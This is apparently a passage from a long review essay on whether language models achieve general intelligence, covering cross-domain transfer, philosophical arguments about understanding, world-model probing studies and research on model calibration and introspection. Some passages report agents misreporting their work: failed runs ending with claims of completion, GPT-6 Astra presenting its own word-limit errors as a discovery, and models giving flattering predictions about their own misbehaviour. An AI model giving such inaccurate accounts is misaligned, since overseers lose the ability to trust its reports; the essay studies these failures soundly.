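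*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 models that are good at mathematics, using an index that is positive when the gains extend to other subjects and negative when the other subjects get worse. Only some of the models also improved in subjects such as science questions and coding. The training method seems to explain much of the difference. Models that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning tended to improve in other subjects too, while models that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost general ability. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

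Transfer can also run mainly in one direction. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes training a model with 4 billion adjustable values by reinforcement on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Every kind of training improved the model's mathematics, though puzzles helped least. Training on other subjects improved its science somewhat, but did almost nothing for its logic or puzzle-solving, which improved mainly with their own examples. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues reported a similar division in 2025 and suggested that some subjects gained from training on others because they were common in the text the models had already been trained on. If this is right, practice on logic helps a model use the mathematics it learned earlier, rather than teaching it new mathematics. That is useful, but it isn't quite the transfer that Poiseuille achieved.

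A model that improves in one subject after training on another may not have transferred knowledge between them. In on-policy distillation, a small model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model guides its choice of words. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that small models trained this way on coding or science questions generally improved at mathematics without seeing a mathematics question. But the teacher was good at mathematics, and its guidance on other questions seems to have passed on some of that ability, so the small models may have improved without applying anything they learned about coding or science.

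Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) asked what two problems need to share for practice on one to help with the other, in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*. Suppose the aim is to improve at probability problems solved by double counting, which means counting the same thing in two ways and setting the results equal. One group of training examples shares the topic but not the method, such as probability problems solved by finding a quantity that never changes. Another group shares the method but not the topic, such as combinatorics problems solved by double counting. The researchers used each set of examples once as the same-topic group and once as the same-method group, so that an unusually good set could not bias the comparison.

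Examples with the same method helped more in all 40 comparisons, which covered five models and 2,800 problems. The comparisons share models and problems, so they are not independent, but such a consistent result is hard to attribute to luck. It suggests that the models learned something about the method that did not depend on the subject, as Chi's physics experts had. However, all of the problems were mathematical, and subjects like probability and combinatorics are much more closely related than plumbing and cardiology.

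There is some evidence of transfer between more distant domains. *Nothing from Something* (2026) reports that small models learned new mathematical ideas faster if they had first trained on ordinary language, and discusses whether words like "nothing" had helped them with zero. In an example of a larger jump, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for the previous version, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its training covered robots in general, so it is uncertain how large the jump was, but a model that mostly handles text and pictures would have to draw heavily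 on what it learned in other domains to do this well.

### Knowledge and checkable answers

ARC Prize doubts that the reasoning of current models is general. Its *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that models can automate a domain if they have enough knowledge of it and the domain offers an exact way to check answers. Programming meets both conditions, because the internet is full of code and a developer can run a program to see if it works. During training, a model can attempt millions of programming problems and learn from the attempts that pass. ARC Prize finds it strange that a model's reasoning depends on domain knowledge, because it thinks human reasoning is not bound by such knowledge.

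People also struggle to reason in domains they know little about, so the contrast with machines is exaggerated. Chi's students could reason, but they knew too little physics to see which problems were alike, and a brilliant lawyer with no medical training will reason badly about a scan. Still, people can make some progress in a domain they know nothing about by exploring it and asking questions.

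By the end of 2026, models could also do this, at least in small worlds such as the ARC-AGI-3 games. Their near-perfect scores are strong evidence against the first condition, or at least a strict reading of it, unless developers had trained the models on many similar games. The scores provide much less evidence about the second condition, because the games signal when a level is complete.

The second condition has better support. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment in which all three took part. In that experiment, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent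 built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a computer with internet access. The original researchers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to the original authors' but discarded them after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget unspent.

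One of the failures looks a lot like knowing plumbing and cardiology separately, because the system as a whole could recognise a bad experiment but did not use that knowledge to design a better one. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and keeping the same approach.

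The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have since replaced both models. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a sign of poor judgment in a larger sample, where 641 of 849 failed runs by ten models in one harness ended with a message that the work was complete.

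### Models doing Epoch AI's work

The research group Epoch AI tested newer models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning a study or designing a chart, and graded their work by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that needed judgment.

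In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Astra surely knew that a model can't answer after running out of words, and would probably have said so if asked. But like most of Gick and Holyoak's participants, it didn't think of this when it needed to.

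The group repeated the trial in November with six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to stay with their first attempt. Two Claude models did match an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. The standard is demanding, because someone still has to find and fix the rest when work meets 82% of the requirements. Epoch has also tested only its own kind of work. It drops tasks that models have mastered, such as a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right first time, so the trial will tend to show models falling short.

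The gap between tasks that a program can mark and tasks that need human judgment may be growing, but models are improving at both. In the Remote Labor Index, which covers work that no program can mark, people judge whether an AI's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. The best result rose from 2.5% of projects to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of this sixfold rise may come from better harnesses, and it is still far slower than the progress on ARC-AGI-3. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even these projects are tidier than most jobs, because each comes with a clear description and can be done in isolation.

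Open-ended tasks usually take longer than checkable ones, have vaguer instructions, and are judged by experts with high standards. Any of these differences could lower a model's score, so the results do not prove that the lack of an exact check during training is the cause. An experiment would be much more informative if it kept the length and instructions the same and changed only whether a program could mark the answer.

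Models have done best in mathematics, which meets both of ARC Prize's conditions because models have been trained on a great deal of it and a computer can check a formal proof. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and says that the model had earlier helped solve long-standing open problems. But solving an open problem need not involve transfer between fields, because a proof can be a great achievement just by pushing a field's usual methods further than anyone had managed. A proof that used a method from a field nobody had thought relevant would be as good an example of transfer as Poiseuille's tubes, and mathematicians can tell the two kinds of proof apart by reading them.

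## Understanding, as distinct from correct answers

A tide table lists the high tides at one port for a year. A sailor can use it to answer most practical questions about the tide there without knowing why tides happen. An oceanographer might give the same answers, but we would say that she understands tides and the table doesn't. People mean at least three things by "understands" here.

On one account, understanding is an ability. An oceanographer who understands tides can explain why most coasts have two high tides a day, predict what would happen if the moon were closer, and apply the same ideas to a port that has no tide table. On this account, to say that someone understands tides is to claim that they could also answer questions nobody has asked yet.

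On a second account, understanding something means having an internal model with the same structure. The oceanographer has in mind a moon, a sun and an ocean that pull on one another as the real ones do, and this explains her ability. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies an account of this kind to neural networks, considering whether a network represents the state of a particular system in the world, such as a board game.

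The third account concerns meaning. When the oceanographer says "moon", she is talking about something she has seen. A machine might produce the same sentence even if the word means nothing to it. Some philosophers think meaning requires the right causal contact with the world, and others think it requires conscious experience.

Tests of behaviour are most relevant to the first account, and studies of a network's internal workings to the second. The third is the hardest to test, and the most famous argument about machine understanding depends on it.

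### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program would answer no, although the story doesn't say so. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle attacked the claim that such a program literally understands the story.

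Searle knew no Chinese. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English, which tells him which symbols to pass out in response to the symbols that come in. The people outside call the incoming symbols stories and questions, and find his answers as good as a native speaker's. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A computer program works on symbols by their shapes alone.
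2. Searle could follow any such program by hand, including one that answers perfectly in Chinese.
3. He would still not understand a word of Chinese.
4. So following a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
5. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that Searle lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese just by running it.

Searle wrote that the symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded people as biological machines that do. But he thought understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, which another material might share but a program alone cannot supply.

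Defenders of the systems reply accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they argue that he is only one part of a system that does, along with the rule book and the scratch paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Searle adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, we might have to say that a stomach understands, because at some level of description it processes information too.

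The weak point in this answer is the inference that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the system inside him. A part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a person's liver weighs a kilogram and a half and the person doesn't. Searle finds it absurd that his head could contain a second understander, but his evidence is his own report, in English, that he understands nothing. If someone asked in Chinese, the reply would be that he understands perfectly well. Preferring the English report assumes that only the English speaker's understanding counts.

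Defenders of the robot reply accept that symbols alone are not enough and propose connecting the computer to a camera and limbs. Searle answers that this concedes his main point, that thought is more than symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some symbols he receives now come from the camera and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. This again tests only the operator's understanding. If a word gets its meaning from the causal chain that links it to things, that chain now exists whether or not the operator knows about it.

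Better performance by machines cannot refute Searle's Chinese room argument, because the argument already assumes that the room answers perfectly. For the same reason, the argument doesn't predict that a machine will fail at any task, so it can't help anyone judge whether a system will give good advice on an unfamiliar problem.

### A machine that stores every conversation

A year later, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block described a machine that raises a different problem. He was arguing against the idea, which underlies many readings of Turing's imitation game, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

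Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every conversation that fits into an hour and in which one party's remarks make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each later remark, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. The machine will respond sensibly for an hour whatever the judge says, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since a clever pun from the machine would show only the wit of the programmer who wrote it.

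Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone watching only one board would think he was a genius. We stop thinking so once we know how he does it, so our ordinary idea of intelligence includes some condition on how a performance is produced.

The machine could never exist. Block uses an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's test might take 100 sentences, which gives

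*(10*<sup>*15*</sup>*)*<sup>*100*</sup> *= 10*<sup>*1500*</sup> *conversations,*

far more than the number of particles in the observable universe, which is around 10<sup>80</sup>.

If intelligence is defined as sensible conversation, a single conceivable exception refutes the definition, however impractical that exception is. But if sensible conversation is only evidence of intelligence, the size of Block's table matters a great deal. No such table would fit in the universe, so a judge who meets a real machine can be sure that it isn't Block's, and the evidence is about as good as it was before.

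The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid this kind of explosion. Block replies that anyone who adds "without an explosion" to the definition of intelligence has accepted his conclusion, because the definition now depends on what happens inside the machine. He is right, but the added condition requires only that a machine get by with a realistic amount of storage and time.

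Language models meet that requirement. A trillion adjustable values could not hold even a tiny fraction of Block's table, so a model that converses well must exploit regularities. Those regularities may be in the subject itself or only in how people talk about it. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and rearranging the user's sentences. It needed only about 200 lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Researchers have to look inside a network or choose their questions very carefully to find out which kind of regularity it relies on.

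### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of the squares already played does not directly show which moves are legal.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The network, Othello-GPT, was given neither the board nor the rules. On new games its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When the researchers picked one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate rose only to 0.02%, so the network was not repeating games from memory.

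They then trained probes, which are small separate networks, to read the colour of each square from Othello-GPT's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when the same kind of probe read a network with random values.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations until the probe's output showed, say, a black disc in place of a white one. They then checked whether the predicted moves fit the altered board. In 1,000 such cases the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, against 2.68 if the change had no effect. The intervention worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach. This is strong evidence that the network uses its record of the board to predict moves.

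*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the early probes were complex enough that they might have computed the Othello board state from a record of the moves, instead of reading it from the network's activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues addressed this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A probe that only weights and adds the activations can read the board from this encoding, and such a probe has little capacity to compute the board state itself.

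Later work has supported this finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a much simpler record, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The results still supported the claim of an internal board, most clearly when discs were encoded as "mine" and "yours".

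A model's internal representation of the board can still be unreliable. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested models trained on board-game moves against opponents designed to make them err. For most models, at least one opponent succeeded nearly every time. Ordinary error rates don't reveal this because they average over typical games. People who know the rules also make slips, but it would be hard to find an opponent who could provoke one in nearly every game.

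### Orbits without gravity

Othello-GPT needs the board in order to do its job. A harder test is whether a network learns the deeper principle behind its data when it could make good predictions without it. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets from the shapes of their orbits, decades before Isaac Newton explained the orbits by a force:

*F = G m*<sub>*1*</sub> *m*<sub>*2*</sub> */ r*<sup>*2*</sup>

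Here *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions of planets outside its training data. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its force predictions for the other points were poor.

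They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best linked the predicted forces to the masses and the distance. It found a different formula in each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force depend on sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*<sub>1</sub>). The same search recovered Newton's law every time when it was applied to the predictions of a simple program that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

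The comparison is slightly unfair because the simple program was given the masses. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues largely made up for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training, which leaves only the distance to vary. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths depend on both masses, and still did not get Newton's law. The strange formulas mean little, because the search returns its best-fitting formula even when the predictions are mostly noise.

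*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so before training, two neighbouring positions were as unrelated to the network as any two words. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only an imprecise map of space, and without accurate distances it was unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

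They trained new networks on plain coordinates and varied how many past positions each network received as input. The scores below measure how well a simple probe could read each quantity, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network was given a long run of past positions, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, but when it was given only two, it computed forces, as Newton did. So transformers can represent forces, and the original failure resulted partly from how the researchers set up the problem. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need no more, so some of the insight came from them and not from the network. Their test was also easier, since every planet orbited an identical sun and the network didn't have to account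 for mass.

The ellipse-fitting network made the more accurate long-range predictions. Its model of orbits was correct but would be useless for a spacecraft that fires its engine. Accuracy on one task did not favour the deeper principle, which is some reason to expect that a system trained only to predict will often learn only the shallower one.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the internal board. They gave every Othello position a random label, trained networks on 100 examples and checked whether different orders of moves that led to the same position got the same label. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one that had never seen a game scored 0.71. The Othello-trained transformer also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same moves. But in the same paper, earlier training on moves helped a transformer learn to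 judge which colour had more discs, raising its accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. The network probably represents the board along with other things, such as the order of play, and uses the board more readily for some tasks than for others.

In a small additional test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given the path of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told what the values represented. The models mostly failed to predict the rest. All three could surely have recited Newton's law, so they must have missed that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

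### Correct definitions and wrong uses

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the pupil can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this assumption works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the syllables go 5-8-5 will define a haiku incorrectly and also write haiku incorrectly. Exams are designed to catch such mistakes. If a machine can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, it may pass the exam without understanding the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

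"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They also got about 28% of judgments wrong when deciding whether an example was genuine. The paper reports this last rate as 55% because it uses a scale on which guessing counts as 100%.

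The researchers also asked models to produce an example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, and the reasoning model o3-mini in under 2%. In another exercise, Claude 3.5 was asked about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly called them third cousins but then did not agree with its own answer.

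The study's main gap is that no people took the test. The researchers reply that their examples include mistakes no one who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for the examples they print, but it doesn't give a human failure rate, and plenty of students can define a Shakespearean sonnet but not write one. Some of the judgments were also debatable, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias. Rhyme and metre are unusually hard for a system that processes text as fragments of words, without sound. Another objection is that one definition is too little evidence of understanding, even in a person. The researchers checked this by also requiring several correct uses before they credited a model with a concept, and the model's later answers improved only modestly.

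All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and o3-mini's low rate of self-contradiction suggests that reasoning before answering reduces the problem. Some of it remains, however. In Epoch AI's trial, GPT-6 Astra treated runs that had hit a word limit as a discovery, which looks like the same gap between knowing something and using it.

### Whether patchy or alien understanding counts

Researchers are divided on how to describe such systems. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer's 2023 survey of the debate cites a poll of 480 language researchers, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some nontrivial sense and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, each with its own strengths, and that large models may have a kind that people don't.

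An unfamiliar method is a poor reason to deny understanding. Block insisted that the inner workings matter, but he also imagined Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, though their minds work quite differently from ours. He thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His objection to the lookup machine is that it only repeats answers its programmers supplied, and that objection doesn't apply to a network that keeps track of a board as "mine" and "yours".

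Patchiness doesn't rule out understanding either, because human understanding is also patchy. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, lower after trying to explain how the devices work. But people's gaps tend to show up when they try to explain, whereas the models in the Potemkin study explained concepts well and then failed to apply them. An employer can therefore learn a lot from a person's good explanation in an interview, but should test a model on actual work.

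Evidence that a system can apply what it has learned may not show that it can learn something new. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) imagines two systems with the same map of six places. Both can find the shortest route between any two places. When both receive reports about a new area, one draws a new map and the other keeps using the old one. No number of questions about the first map would have revealed this difference. On this view, Othello-GPT deserves credit for tracking a board and applying the rules to positions absent from its training data. Whether it could work out another game is a separate question. Its training procedure extracted the rules from 20 million games, but the finished network does not include that procedure.

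Wu's distinction also applies to the newest models. GPT-6 Astra drew new maps from its own observations when it turned unfamiliar games into what ARC Prize calls "compact symbolic world models", and it then used those maps to win. On the first two accounts of understanding, this is better evidence than anything in the Othello studies, at least for small worlds with fixed rules. Searle would not have counted it as understanding, since he could have followed Astra's program by hand without knowing he was playing a game.

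## Self-awareness and whether generality needs it

GPT-6 Astra could build a working model of an unfamiliar game, but such a model need not include the player. Some definitions of AGI, such as Goertzel and Pennachin's, also ask for self-understanding. Whether a general system needs it depends on what the word covers, because people use "self-awareness" for at least five different things:

- Self-recognition is the ability to identify one's own body, image or work as one's own.
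- Self-knowledge means knowing facts about oneself and one's situation, such as one's name or job.
- Metacognition is monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, for example noticing that one has forgotten a phone number.
- Introspection is access to one's own internal states that does not depend on observing one's behaviour from outside.
- Conscious self-experience means that being oneself feels like something.

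One kind of self-awareness can exist without another. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, often let them choose whether to take a memory test on it. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining the test earned a food pellet, which the monkeys liked less than peanuts. They scored higher on tests they chose than on tests they had to take, and they declined more often when Hampton had shown them no picture. This looks like metacognition, yet rhesus monkeys without special training usually fail the mirror test, in which an animal has to notice a mark on its own face. Similarly, some people with severe face blindness may not recognise themselves in a photograph, but they know who they are and what they are thinking.

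Hampton's result leaves open whether monkeys introspect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, recall that critics explained such findings without assuming any self-monitoring. A monkey might, for instance, respond directly to a weak memory without representing the memory as weak. The same doubt applies to machines. A model that correctly calls itself GPT-4o has some self-knowledge, but Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) point out in *Looking Inward* that it probably got this fact from its training data or prompt.

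### The argument for a self-model

The case that a general agent needs some form of self-awareness goes roughly like this:

1. A general agent has to act in domains that are unfamiliar to it.
2. To act well there, it has to judge what it can do, so that it knows when to go ahead, practise first or ask for help.
3. Judging this requires keeping track of its own knowledge and limits.
4. Keeping track of them requires a representation of itself.
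5. So a general agent must represent itself.

*Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large models on command-line tasks, gives a practical version of the second step. An agent has to estimate its chance of success to decide how much effort to make and when to hand over to a stronger model. The step is most convincing when mistakes have serious consequences. A player who misjudges an ARC-AGI-3 game loses a few moves and learns something, but a surgeon has to know before an unfamiliar operation whether to refer the patient.

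If the argument works, it shows that an agent needs metacognition about its abilities and some self-knowledge, such as knowing which tools it has. It doesn't show that the agent needs self-recognition or introspection. An agent could know its limits without being able to recognize its own essays, and a driver who has failed ten times to park in a small space can tell from those failures that she is bad at it.

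Even if generality requires a system to represent its own limits and act on them, it may not require conscious experience. A phone does this when it estimates how long its battery will last and dims its screen accordingly, but hardly anyone thinks phones have conscious experiences. Some theories hold that consciousness is a sufficiently rich self-model. Someone who accepts one of these theories could argue that generality requires consciousness too, but the theory would be an extra premise, far more disputed than the others.

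### A record of past performance

On one view, a general agent needs accurate estimates of its abilities, but it could get them from an outside record instead of introspection. Similarly, an employer can often predict how a worker will do on a job by reading the worker's file.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, defend something like this view. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's 78.2%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always guessed "correct" would have done at least as well as either model.

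Their next result is better evidence. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on a record of which questions eight models had answered correctly. Its predictions of whether Llama3-70B's answers were right were 2.4 percentage points more accurate than predictions based on Llama's own confidence, and it was much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

However, the record helped less with unfamiliar material, which is the case the self-model argument is about. The small model's skill carried over well to models it had not trained on, but less well to a new set of questions, where it needed results from 5% of the set to calibrate its confidence.

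The objection therefore changes the conclusion more than it refutes the argument. Some part of the whole system still has to represent what it can do, but that part could be a log in the harness. In a domain where the log is empty, a quick trial run may be the best way to find out what the system can do, and the same may be true for people.

### How well models know when they are right

A system is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it calls 80% certain are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Like people, they tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

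In one set of questions, models had to guess the age at which someone would die, given only the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and then state how likely the guess was to fall within a given margin of the truth. When the margin was one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Over the whole set, reasoning models were much better calibrated, with 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, compared with 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy for the other models.

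ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models with a human volunteer on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The measure was the Brier score:

*Brier score = average of (p − y)*<sup>*2*</sup>

Here *p* is the stated probability of being right, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, and the volunteer scored 0.105.

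Gemini's near tie with the volunteer partly reflects its higher accuracy, which the Brier score also rewards. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, Gemini would have scored about 0.143 and the volunteer about 0.208. Judging answers individually cut the volunteer's score by half and Gemini's by just over a quarter. However, one volunteer is a very small sample, and this one had internet access and only a minute per question.

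Models have been much less reliable at judging their own work on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a fresh copy of each model how likely the finished work was to be correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but its success rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Asking the copy to look for bugs first reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. The copies could read the code but not run it, so the test was more like reviewing a colleague's work than introspection.

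In *Blind Spots*, models estimated their chances of success before starting and were again too optimistic. On one set of tasks, the best of them overestimated by 13 percentage points and the worst by 38. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that several leading models became less overconfident with experience, but all of them remained overconfident.

Good calibration does not require self-knowledge. A student who expects to fail quantum mechanics may be right simply because most students fail it. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested for this by asking 20 models whether they could solve problems from six benchmarks. When one model said yes and another said no, the one that said yes was barely more likely to do better, and this advantage disappeared after controlling for overall ability. On factual questions,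 the models seemed to find the same ones hard and to differ mainly in how readily they said yes.

Mathematics looked like an exception until Moran and Whiting noticed that reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, were trying to solve it. They excluded this as a workaround because they wanted to measure self-knowledge. Trying the problem is a good way for a general agent to find out whether it can solve it if that takes a minute, but is useless for a problem that takes a month.

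### Predicting one's own behaviour

If a model can introspect, it should know things about itself that an equally well-informed outsider does not. Binder and colleagues tested this by asking models what they would do in imagined situations. For example, a model might have to give the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

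"Looking Inward" (Binder et al., 2024) tested whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers trained Llama 70B on many facts about its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama, then tested both on new kinds of prompts. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training, its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%), although nobody had trained it to predict the change.

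Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its own answer and then reads off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict the tone of a film review they would write, since a whole review is too long to simulate before answering. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer under pressure. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

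*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another possibility, that a model may predict itself better than another model can because the two differ in other ways. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses a benchmark designed to rule out such explanations and still reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies.

The advantage seems to disappear for broader questions, such as how often a model will lie under pressure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared the behaviour of nine models in nine evaluations with several kinds of prediction. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means that there was no such relation.

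| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given a record of its own behaviour | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

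Models predicted their own behavior no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, and their predictions about themselves were more flattering. Reluctance to admit misbehavior may explain part of this failure, since a model that always denies misbehaving gets a correlation of zero even if it somehow represents the truth. But reluctance does not easily explain why an outsider made better use of the model's own record. The leading models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did not do detectably better than the smaller ones.

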